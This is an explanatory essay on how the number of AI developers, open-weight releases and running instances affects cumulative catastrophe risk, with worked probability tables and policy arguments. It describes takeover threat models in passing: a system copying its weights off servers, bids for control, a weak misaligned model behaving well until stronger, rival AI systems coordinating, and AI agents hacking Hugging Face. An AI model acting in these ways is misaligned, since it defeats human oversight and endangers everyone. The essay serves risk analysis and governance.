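# How many developers and deployments multiply the number of critical attempts

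## The argument in outline and the arithmetic behind it

One argument in AI safety holds that the danger of an irreversible catastrophe from AI grows with the number of chances to cause one. Even if one developer tests its systems carefully and corrects its mistakes, rivals may build equally powerful systems, some of them may publish theirs for anyone to download, and each system may run in many copies. If every one of these adds its own chance of disaster, the total risk may be large even when the risk from any one of them looks small. The probability theory is elementary, but people disagree about whether it applies here.

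A *critical attempt* is the building or running of an AI system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if misaligned or misused. Because the catastrophe must be irreversible, this class is narrower than it may seem. In *Safety Cases*, a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count any large-scale devastation above a chosen severity as a catastrophe, for example thousands of deaths. A society can recover from thousands of deaths and change its rules. It can't do so after an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is the kind of event Gan (2026) considers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

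The definition covers both building and running a system because the two are dangerous in different ways. Gan, an economist, separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using a model of a given strength, which builds up month by month. If every developer paused training, the danger from training would stop during the pause, but the danger from models already in use would continue.

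An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned from data and stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A *frontier developer* is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest capability of the time. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Clymer and colleagues use the example of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with its millions of instances of the model GPT-4. Most frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and, as defined in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), can then use and modify without restriction.

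The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *alignment* as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on the context. Here, an aligned system pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, and a misaligned one doesn't.

The word "legitimately" is included because a catastrophe can come about in two ways, which call for different precautions. In an accident with misaligned AI, the system does something nobody asked for, such as escaping its developer's control. In deliberate misuse, a person wants the harm and the system helps, perhaps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in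 place and how they test them. He writes that loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The two can also overlap, since a misaligned system might work with a malicious person.

The difference also affects what to count. One flawed system is enough to cause an accident, so the relevant count seems to be the number of developers and models. Misuse requires only one malicious person with access to a capable system, and a single model may have millions of users.

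### Retries, critical attempts and the argument itself

Engineers usually learn by failing. A developer trains a model, finds in testing that it invents facts or ignores instructions, works out why, and trains it again. The failure takes time and money, but what the developer learns from it makes the next version better. With enough of these safe retries, people can master very difficult things.

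A critical attempt that ends in catastrophe yields no such lesson, or none that anyone can use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group, argues that regulators have to assess the risk in advance because they can't wait to evaluate the damage when a single failure is irreversible. What a developer learned from weaker systems may still help a great deal, but how much is uncertain because the stronger system may behave in ways the weaker ones never did.

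A critical attempt can go wrong without ending in catastrophe. If a system capable of causing a catastrophe tries to copy its own weights off the company's servers, and the staff notice and shut it down, that is a *caught failure*. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond by watching all similar systems more closely. The *per-attempt risk*, *p*, is the probability that one critical attempt ends in catastrophe, so it is smaller than the probability that something goes wrong. If a system has a 10% chance of making a serious bid for control, and such a bid has a 10% chance of succeeding, then *p* is 1%.

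With these terms the argument is short:

1. Some attempts to build or run AI systems are critical: if they end in catastrophe, nobody can take them back.
2. Each critical attempt carries some risk of ending in catastrophe, even when the people making it are careful.
3. Many actors will make critical attempts, through separate laboratories, open-weight releases and deployed instances.
4. Therefore the *cumulative risk*, the probability that at least one of these attempts ends in catastrophe, is high even if the risk of each is low.

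*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a version of this reasoning in which more relevant actors raise the risk that some failure occurs if avoiding failure takes a substantial level of caution and social responsibility. The condition matters because if powerful systems were safe by default, so that even a careless developer could hardly go wrong, a hundred developers would be little more dangerous than one.

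The argument also doesn't yet specify how much risk each actor takes or how many actors there are, and without both numbers we can't conclude that the total risk is high. A one-in-a-billion risk taken ten times, for example, is still negligible.

### Deriving the cumulative risk

Start with the chance that things go well. If one attempt ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, it avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose also that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another. Then the chance that two attempts both avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that *n* attempts all do so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever probability remains belongs to the cases in which at least one attempt ends in catastrophe:

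**cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Multiplying through all *n* attempts gives the right result even though a catastrophe would end the series. The chance that the catastrophe comes exactly at attempt *k* is the chance of *k* − 1 safe attempts followed by a fatal one, and adding these chances from the first attempt to the *n*th gives the same formula.

For small risks, a shortcut is to multiply the number of attempts by the risk of each, which gives *np*. The table compares this with the exact values.

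| Attempts (*n*) | Shortcut *np*, at *p* = 1% | Exact cumulative risk, at *p* = 1% | Exact cumulative risk, at *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 70% | about 50% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 200% | 87% | 18% |

The shortcut *np* is nearly right at ten attempts. At a hundred it gives a 100% chance of catastrophe, when there is still a 37% chance of avoiding one, and at two hundred it gives an impossible probability of 200%. The error arises because adding the separate risks counts a case in which attempts 3 and 8 would both have been fatal as two catastrophes instead of one. Such overlaps are rare while *np* is small. The first correction is to subtract *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *p*². At ten attempts this lowers the estimate by 0.45 percentage points, from 10% to 9.55%, which is almost exactly the true figure. At a hundred it subtracts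 49.5 points, and by then the shortcut is too inaccurate to use as an estimate. Because the shortcut always errs on the high side, *np* is still a valid upper limit on the cumulative risk.

Continuous risk behaves in much the same way. Gan uses a *hazard*, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − *e*^(−0.12) (where *e* is roughly 2.718), or about 11%. The accumulated hazard can exceed one because it isn't a probability. For example, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39.

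If each attempt carries a risk *p*, the cumulative risk reaches one half after roughly 0.69/*p* attempts, which is about 14 attempts at a risk of 5% each, 69 at 1%, and 693 at 0.1%. To hold the cumulative risk of a hundred attempts to 1%, the risk of each attempt must be no more than about one in ten thousand. That standard is demanding for a technology whose failures are hard to predict, which is why the argument worries people who don't think any single project is especially reckless.

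One option proposed by the AI Futures Project would require each frontier company to stay below a given level of existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. For illustration, the group assumes three frontier companies and a total risk of around 40%, which it translates into roughly 1% per company per month. It estimates that the most dangerous stretch of development would last a year and a half at full speed. Three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is 42%, close to the group's starting figure. But a regulated industry would move more slowly. If the same stretch took thirty months and each company used its full 1% every month, the total risk would be about 60%. Even a monthly limit that sounds strict can therefore allow a high total risk, depending on how many months and companies it covers.

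The same proposal compares these attempts with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. At that rate, a hundred million flight-hours would carry as much risk as ten critical attempts at 1% each. So many flight-hours are tolerable because each adds very little risk, and because a crash leaves people alive to investigate it and learn from it.

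### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation is mathematically uncontroversial. Clymer and colleagues write the same expression for the many AI subsystems that one company might deploy, where a subsystem could be, for instance, a model instance and the programs that monitor it. They call this model naive and set it aside, partly because developers react to the failures they catch. Their objection concerns the four assumptions one has to make before putting in any numbers.

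The formula needs a clear unit. An attempt might be a training run, a company's month of operation or a single running instance, and a 1% risk means something different in each case. Any of these units can work if the risk is adjusted to match (1% a month is about 11% a year), but it is easy to mistakenly apply a risk that seems plausible for a whole company to each of a million instances.

The arithmetic also treats *p* as constant. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If the risk only differs between developers, it is easy to account for by multiplying together each developer's own chance of staying safe, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economic model of competing developers, does in its base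 case. It is harder to account for a risk that falls as developers learn from one another's failures, or rises as they hurry to keep up.

For the multiplication to be valid, the attempts must also be independent. In the extreme case, ten systems share a single hidden flaw, so either all of them fail or none does. If the flaw has a 1% chance of being present, the cumulative risk is 1%, the same as for one system.

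Lastly, the calculation needs a value for *n*, and the number of developers may be a poor guide to it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* includes an alternative case in which only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster. If ten developers each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6% in the base case but 1% in the alternative, and it would still be 1% with a hundred developers. In another economic model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the number of laboratories matters less directly. For a given share of resources devoted to research, the hazard from the whole industry doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, but each laboratory races harder when it has more competitors, so an extra developer adds danger mainly by changing how the others behave.

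Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions. Some hold that each added developer, release or copy brings another chance of disaster, so safety requires limiting their number or how fast they advance. Others hold that more developers add little danger or even reduce it. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, for example, Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread widely.

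## The case that every added developer adds danger

The best-known argument that each new developer adds another chance of disaster comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2022 he published a list of reasons he expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches capable people at every kind of mental work, to kill everyone. The third is that people have to get such a system right on the "first critical try". In the fourth and fifth, he argues that a careful developer can't escape the problem by waiting or by building something harmless.

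### Why waiting and building weak systems don't help

Yudkowsky's fourth point is that actors with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power will become able to build AGI, because the chips that train AI are all over the world and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. He gave no calculation for these numbers, but his argument only requires the number of such actors to keep growing.

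In Yudkowsky's view, if the leaders all agreed to hold back, they would gain time but still face a deadline, because weaker actors would keep catching up. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives rough figures for the delay. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

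The same paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, even if the chips never improved.

A delay still has value if researchers use it to make AI safer. Yudkowsky worries that developers face both a deadline and a lack of retries. He thinks either would be a grave threat by itself, even if people had unlimited safe retries before the deadline or unlimited time to prepare for a single try.

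Yudkowsky's fifth point concerns developers who build only weak, safe systems. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. Building a system too weak to cause a catastrophe isn't a critical attempt, so it leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. His usual example of the next builder was Facebook's AI laboratory, which would build a dangerous system six months later.

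A powerful system that merely behaves well has the same limitation. Suppose two developers each make one critical attempt with a 90% risk. If the attempts are independent, the cumulative risk is 99%. If the first developer cuts its risk to 3%, the total only falls to about 90%, because the second developer is as dangerous as before. For this reason, Yudkowsky concluded that the first safe AGI would have to carry out a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

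A careful developer might even help create its rivals. The AI researcher Connor Leahy argues this in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026), where ASI stands for *artificial superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Leahy thinks anyone who works out how to build a controllable superintelligence will also have learned how to build an uncontrollable one, which is far easier. An employee who leaves, or a rival who reads the project's papers, could then build the dangerous version. A reader of Leahy's post replied that people would tend to follow instructions for a safe superintelligence if simple enough ones existed. That seems right, but nobody has such instructions yet, and the reader saw a ban as a way to gain time to write them.

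Yudkowsky's more recent work complicates his premise about hardware. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, point out that only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the key machines. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. As long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, they think governments could find and monitor every relevant data centre. The spread of dangerous capabilities could therefore be stopped, but only if governments act worldwide and restrict research as well as chips, since better algorithms would otherwise make ever smaller data centres dangerous.

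### "If anyone builds it"

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is a claim about both how far the damage would reach and how likely it is.

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that who should regulate a product depends on how far its harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can each make their own rules. But a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet. A ban that left data centres legal in Iceland alone would protect nobody, so he thinks only an international agreement will work.

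The claim about likelihood is that no developer knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, so good intentions and promises of care make no difference. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, rejects the idea that the "good guys" should build it first. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," it says. It compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a well-understood machine and a safety manual, even though they neglected the manual.

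*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that even a single international project is unlikely to succeed, and compares it to a worldwide collaboration of alchemists, which can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can.

The draft treaty rests mainly on the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence, and they argue that the ban therefore has to apply everywhere. They share the book's pessimism about alignment, but their case doesn't depend on it, since they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement also uses milder wording than the book, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with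 present methods.

The claim about reach is much easier to accept than the claim about likelihood. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can still agree that if humanity loses control of a superintelligence in one country, people in every other country are in danger too. That is enough reason for everyone to be concerned about each developer, but how concerned they should be also depends on the likelihood.

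### Several routes to catastrophe

So far the danger has been a misaligned system that escapes control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that success against this danger would leave several others. They count as catastrophic any event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, which includes some disasters that humanity could recover from, and they list five routes to one:

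- A misaligned AGI takes power from humanity.
- A person or group in control of an aligned AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid advances in AI disrupt one part of society after another, until the weakened whole collapses beyond recovery.
- People hand more and more decisions to aligned AI systems because of competition, until nobody can take control back.

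Even if every frontier developer solved alignment and applied the solution to all its systems, this alone would remove only the first route. That route would stay open if one laboratory solved alignment but its rivals didn't. Aligned systems might help people deal with the other four, as the authors grant, but much of the protection would have to come from political agreements and laws. A catastrophe could also come late, if the first AGI were safe enough but a stronger successor weren't, or if people prevented misuse for years and then failed.

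The five routes rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Rejecting one may even strengthen the case for another. If a misaligned takeover is unrealistic, for example, deliberate misuse may be more likely, because people can then rely on AGI to do what they want.

The paper gives no probabilities, but the formula for cumulative risk applies to routes as well as developers. If each route independently carried a 3% risk, the total would be about 14%, and removing misaligned takeover would lower it only to 11%. If misaligned takeover carried a 90% risk and the others 3% each, the total would be 91%, and removing it would again leave 11%. Whether alignment is a small part of the problem or nearly all of it therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

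The paper criticizes racing to build AGI before one's rivals, but the case for limiting the number of developers is stronger for some routes than for others. Misuse becomes more likely as more people control powerful systems. A preventive war needs at least two rival powers, and competition drives the gradual handover of decisions, so a single worldwide project would reduce both dangers. But it would also give its leaders an unusual opportunity to dominate everyone else.

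### How much depends on the per-attempt risk

The argument depends more on the size of the per-attempt risk *p* than on any other premise. The table compares one developer with ten, assuming that each makes one critical attempt and that the attempts are independent.

| Risk per attempt (*p*) | One developer | Ten developers | Added by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.99999999% | 10 points |
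| 23% | 23% | 93% | 70 points |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 23 points |

If each developer has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, the first brings almost all the danger, although adding nine more cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in ten to one in ten billion. At 3% each, going from one developer to ten raises a fairly small risk to about one in four. The number of developers matters most when that chance is about 23%, because one developer would probably avoid catastrophe and ten almost certainly wouldn't.

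Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on there being many developers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, whereas shutting down a coal-fired power station makes the world a little less warm. He argues that other companies would buy the chips a closed company no longer needed, so the closure wouldn't remove an attempt for long. He also considers the risk from the remaining developers overwhelming. If *p* were 3% and nobody replaced the closed company, AI would be much more like coal, because closing one developer out of ten would lower the cumulative risk from 26% to 24%, a reduction of nearly a tenth.

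*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives several reasons for putting *p* as high as 90%, including that reliable software usually arrives long after unreliable software and that today's AI is opaque even to its makers. The post also argues that many paths lead to disaster and few to a good outcome, but concedes that this proves little by itself, since NASA's rocket launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once.

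The post quotes Aryeh Englander's objection that many informed people hold theories that imply a much lower risk, and that the estimate should be lower because there is some chance they are right. Yudkowsky answers that adding optimists to a project won't make a flying machine with basic design problems fly. He is right that the number of optimists proves nothing, but Englander is asking how Yudkowsky can be so sure the design problems exist.

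Suppose someone gives equal odds to a *p* of 90% and a *p* of 3%. The risk is then about 47% with one developer and 63% with ten. Averaging the two values of *p* first would give over 99% for ten developers, which is wrong because the problem is either hard for all ten or manageable for all ten. The number of developers matters to this person, but less than finding out how hard alignment is.

Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that the middle range was unlikely. He wrote that if developers got the risk clearly below near-certainty, they could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. His fourth and fifth points would matter most in that case, because a developer whose own system was fairly safe would still have to worry about everyone else's.

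Published estimates of the danger don't settle which row of the table applies. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but this is the total risk from however many developers each expert has in mind. If ten independent attempts carry equal risk, a 10% total means a risk of about 1% per attempt. Using 10% as *p* for each of ten developers would give a total of 65%, far above the experts' estimate.

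The size of the risk also affects how many people are willing to take it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power. If ten governments each took this gamble independently, the cumulative risk would be about 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood them would refuse to build superintelligence and help to enforce a ban. But if leaders believe the risk is 5% when it is really 90%, many may go ahead, and the first attempt will probably end in catastrophe.

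## The case that more developers add little danger, or reduce it

Many people who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously still doubt that each new developer adds much to it. Some think that only the few leading developers make critical attempts, and that the others are too far behind to matter. Others think that a world with many developers is safer than a world with one, because rivals keep one another in check. It is hard to hold both views, because the second relies on the followers being close behind the leaders.

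### Only the leaders count

By the time a follower builds a system of a given strength, a leader has usually built a similar one without anything irreversible happening, and the world has had some time to adjust. On this view, the formula for cumulative risk is correct, but most developers shouldn't be counted in *n*.

Suppose three leaders each make one critical attempt with a 3% risk, and twenty followers later build similar systems. If the followers' attempts are just as dangerous, the cumulative risk is about 50%. If the leaders' experience cuts each follower's risk to 0.1%, the cumulative risk is 10.5%, and the leaders account for 8.7 points of it. The twenty followers together add about 1.8 points, which is less than a fourth leader would add.

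If the leader survives its attempt, the next developer has reason to lower its estimate of the risk. The person who gives equal odds to a *p* of 90% and a *p* of 3% puts the risk of the first attempt at about 47%. If that attempt goes well, the pessimistic theory loses most of its credibility, because under that theory success had only a 10% chance. The estimate for a second, similar attempt falls to about 11%, and after three safe attempts it is close to 3%. But a few successes can't show that the risk is as low as 0.1%, because three safe attempts in a row are almost as likely at a risk of 3% as at 0.1%.

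The follower's attempt also has to resemble the leader's in the ways that affect safety. A leader may have survived because it watched its system closely and kept the weights on its own servers. If a follower copies the system without those precautions, the leader's survival doesn't show that the follower's attempt is safe.

The world also takes time to adjust. Defenders can use a leader's model to find and repair weaknesses in software before followers have anything as good, but that window may be short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has defended open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the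 system was working, since more people were joining the effort to patch the internet. He also expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If it takes much longer than four months, followers will have models as good as the one defenders started with while the repairs are still under way.

The blog post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 2026) reaches the same conclusion about followers with a different argument. It argues that the biggest current danger is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, until one is too powerful for anyone to contain. According to danielms, current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to start this process and can't work for long enough on their own, and laboratories behind the frontier lack the enormous computing power the research requires.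 Frontier companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and danielms thinks this gap is probably widening.

In the post, danielms therefore calls on governments to stop frontier development and considers a ban on open-weight models unnecessary for that purpose. danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models. A halt at the frontier alone would spare that company's business and hold back its strongest competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

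The claim about a widening gap seems to conflict with Hedlin (2026), who writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models are catching up with the best American closed ones. Both could be right, because Hedlin is writing about capability in general, whereas danielms means the ability to do AI research and includes models that the leaders haven't released. Followers could stay close behind on the products anyone can buy and still lose ground in AI research, the one ability that danielms thinks makes an attempt critical.

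The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also thinks the main danger lies inside the leading laboratories. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before a company may use a new model to train its successor. As AdamYedidia explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), Patel wants that period to start only when the company releases the model to the public. Users might get around the safeguards and do harm, but Patel considers this a smaller risk than letting the model build its successor, so a company unwilling to release the model shouldn't use it for that either. This ranking makes sense if the main danger is misalignment, but less so if it is misuse, since a model that obediently helps with a biological weapon may be safer kept inside the company.

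*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* disputes the focus on leaders. The post objects that scenarios like *AI 2027*, a well-known one from the AI Futures Project, trace nearly all the important effects of AI to closed models controlled by one or two laboratories and governments, although powerful open models are already widespread.

The remedy in danielms's post also has a problem, because followers matter little only while somebody is ahead of them. If governments stopped the leaders, the strongest followers would reach the frontier and start making critical attempts. The bill that danielms points to is before the US Congress, and MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only months. Some people who aren't worried about today's open-weight models accept that later ones could be dangerous but expect governments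 to end open-weight releases before the models can cause an existential catastrophe.

### Rivals that check one another

Those who think rivalry protects people welcome trailing developers catching up. Their main fear is a system with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could disempower humanity if it tried. Once such a system exists, people's safety depends entirely on whether it chooses to try. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system ever gains such an advantage. A system that escaped its developer's control would then face capable opposition, and people would have time to shut it down.

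Much of that opposition would probably have to come from other AI systems. Keeping a superintelligent system out of a computer network, or understanding what it is doing, may take another superintelligent system. Copies of the same model are poorly suited to guarding against one another because they may all have the same goals. Systems from rival developers have at least been trained differently, so their goals may differ.

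If this works, adding developers raises the number of attempts but lowers each attempt's chance of success. Suppose every developer's system has a 10% chance of making a serious bid for control. With only one developer, little opposes the system, so assume its bid succeeds half the time. The total risk is then 5%. The table shows the total risk with ten developers, if their attempts are independent.

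| Chance that a bid succeeds | Risk per attempt (*p*) | Cumulative risk with ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Ten developers are safer than one only if their presence makes each bid about ten times less likely to succeed, and nobody knows whether it would. If rivalry cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, it would greatly help each developer, but the total risk would still be almost twice as high as with one.

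An incident in July 2026 is a small example of one developer's model helping against another's. AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's questions about the attack triggered the security filters of closed models, so it used an open model to analyse the attack, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The open model helped people understand the attack afterwards, but to stop a system from taking over, rival systems would have to act during the attempt.

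The AI systems used to restrain a powerful system might also join it. If people need several systems to restrain one, those systems together may be stronger than the people are. If they coordinated, they could have a decisive strategic advantage even if none had one alone. People could make this harder by monitoring how the systems communicate. They could also rely more on tools whose behaviour humans can verify, and on technologies that make defence easier than attack. These measures seem more promising against systems slightly above human ability than against systems whose interactions no human can follow.

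Rivals also need to be fairly close in strength to check one another. If the leaders are pulling away in AI research, as danielms believes, the followers are less dangerous but also less useful as a check. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a proposal to handicap the leader, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everybody else could. Its proposer argues that the frontier would then stand still by definition and that no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power. But the frontier could still move, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one and become the new leader. The rule would be more likely to narrow the gaps between developers than to stop them all from advancing.

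Many defenders of open models think the power that needs checking is held by people. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) grants that many leaders of frontier laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system." He worries that the incentives of a few organisations are concentrating power, although nobody planned this. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter that likewise favours competition, wider access and more control for users, although its signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy,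 describes open models as the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. However, authoritarian governments can also download these models and have more computers to run them on.

This argument concerns only the danger that a person or group uses aligned AI to dominate everyone else. The danger of misuse remains, as some supporters of openness say. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that safe ones spread development and safety work among many people and let outsiders inspect how a developer trained them. But the paper also acknowledges that nobody can undo a release, and recommends proceeding in stages as the evidence allows. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, agrees that openness decentralises control and has usually done more good than harm in software,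 but argues that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to open.

Several developers could check one another without publishing their weights, so someone can favour having many developers and still oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models.

### A first try or a last try?

Some critics also object to Yudkowsky's phrase "first critical try" because it can suggest that everything depends on the first general AI anyone builds. They reply that the first general systems were too weak to disempower humanity, even if they had turned out badly. If capability grows step by step, developers get many chances to align systems that can't yet take over, and each one teaches them something about the next. The system that disempowers humanity would then be the last try. The critics add that it might hardly be humanity's own try, since AI would have done much of the research behind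 it.

Part of this dispute is about words. Yudkowsky doesn't count the weaker systems that come before the first critical attempt. An attempt is the "last try" only if it ends in catastrophe. If the first system with a decisive strategic advantage is aligned, developers may go on to build stronger ones, and each of those has to go well too.

The substantive disagreement is about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in conditions where mistakes did less harm. AI developers may be able to practise in the same way, especially if each new system closely resembles the one before. But unlike a rocket, a misaligned system that is too weak to take over has a reason to behave well until it is stronger, so its good record may be poor evidence of what it will do later.

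Extra developers would produce more caught failures for everyone to study, provided they report them. But they would also pressure one another to move on before anyone had finished studying those failures.

### The questions in dispute

Yudkowsky and those who disagree with him give different answers to nine questions:

1. What counts as one critical attempt? If only a single system with a decisive strategic advantage counts, few developers may ever make one. If several weaker systems can take over together, counting developers one by one will miss the danger.
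2. Do attempts fail independently? Rival systems can't protect people from a flaw that all of them share.
3. Do well-meaning developers in large numbers go ahead too often? Even if all of them judge the risk honestly, the most optimistic one may act when the rest would wait.
4. Does the least careful developer set the risk for everyone? It does if one escaped system is enough for a catastrophe, but not if other systems can contain it.
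5. Do later developers learn from earlier failures? Followers are much safer than leaders only if they copy the leaders' precautions as well as their methods.
6. How fast does the ability to make a critical attempt spread? Defenders can do far more in five years than in four months.
7. What does releasing a model's weights do to the number of attempts? It gives more people the means to attack, but also more people the means to defend themselves.
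8. Does one aligned success end the danger? The pivotal act that Yudkowsky had in mind takes the kind of dominance that supporters of rivalry want to prevent.
9. Would merging the frontier projects lower the risk? It would mean fewer attempts, but also fewer rivals to keep one another in check.

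## What counts as one critical attempt

A year of AI development might contain five critical attempts or twenty million, depending on what one counts. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model runs as a million instances. If the chance of catastrophe over the year is 10%, and the attempts are independent and equally dangerous, the risk per attempt is as follows.

| Unit | Number in the year | Risk per unit (*p*) |
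|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 2.1% |
| Month | 12 | 0.87% |
| Model | 20 | 0.53% |
| Instance | 20 million | about 5 in a billion |

Each figure comes from working backwards through the formula for cumulative risk. The chance of a safe year is 90%, and 0.979 to the fifth power is about 0.9, so each developer has a 97.9% chance of staying safe and a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

All four rows describe the same danger, so a larger *n* can be interpreted only if *p* is defined for the same unit. For example, applying a per-developer estimate of 2.1% to each of the twenty models gives a misleading yearly risk of 34%.

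The choice of unit matters when the numbers change, because it implies a claim about what makes the danger grow. Suppose every model runs as two million instances instead of one million. If each instance carries its own risk of 5 in a billion, the yearly risk rises from 10% to 19%. If the danger depends only on how the developer trained the model, the risk stays at 10%.

### From training runs to months

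A count of *training runs* includes systems that never reach the public, which matters if a model could escape or sabotage research while its developer is still testing it. But it leaves out what the model can access after training, and the same model is more dangerous with access to the internet and a company's servers than in a sealed test environment. Counting *models* has much the same weakness, and the total also depends on how developers divide their work into releases, since four large releases may contain the same changes as forty small updates.

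Clymer and colleagues instead assess a *deployment decision*, which is a proposal to use a collection of AI systems in a particular setting, such as giving a thousand test users access through a chat page. The collection includes the models, the software around them and the people who review their outputs, so a single decision can cover millions of instances. Use inside the company also counts. The decision applies for a fixed period, and extending it requires a new assessment. This unit suits a regulator because somebody can refuse each proposal. It is less useful for dangers that depend on what other developers do after the approval.

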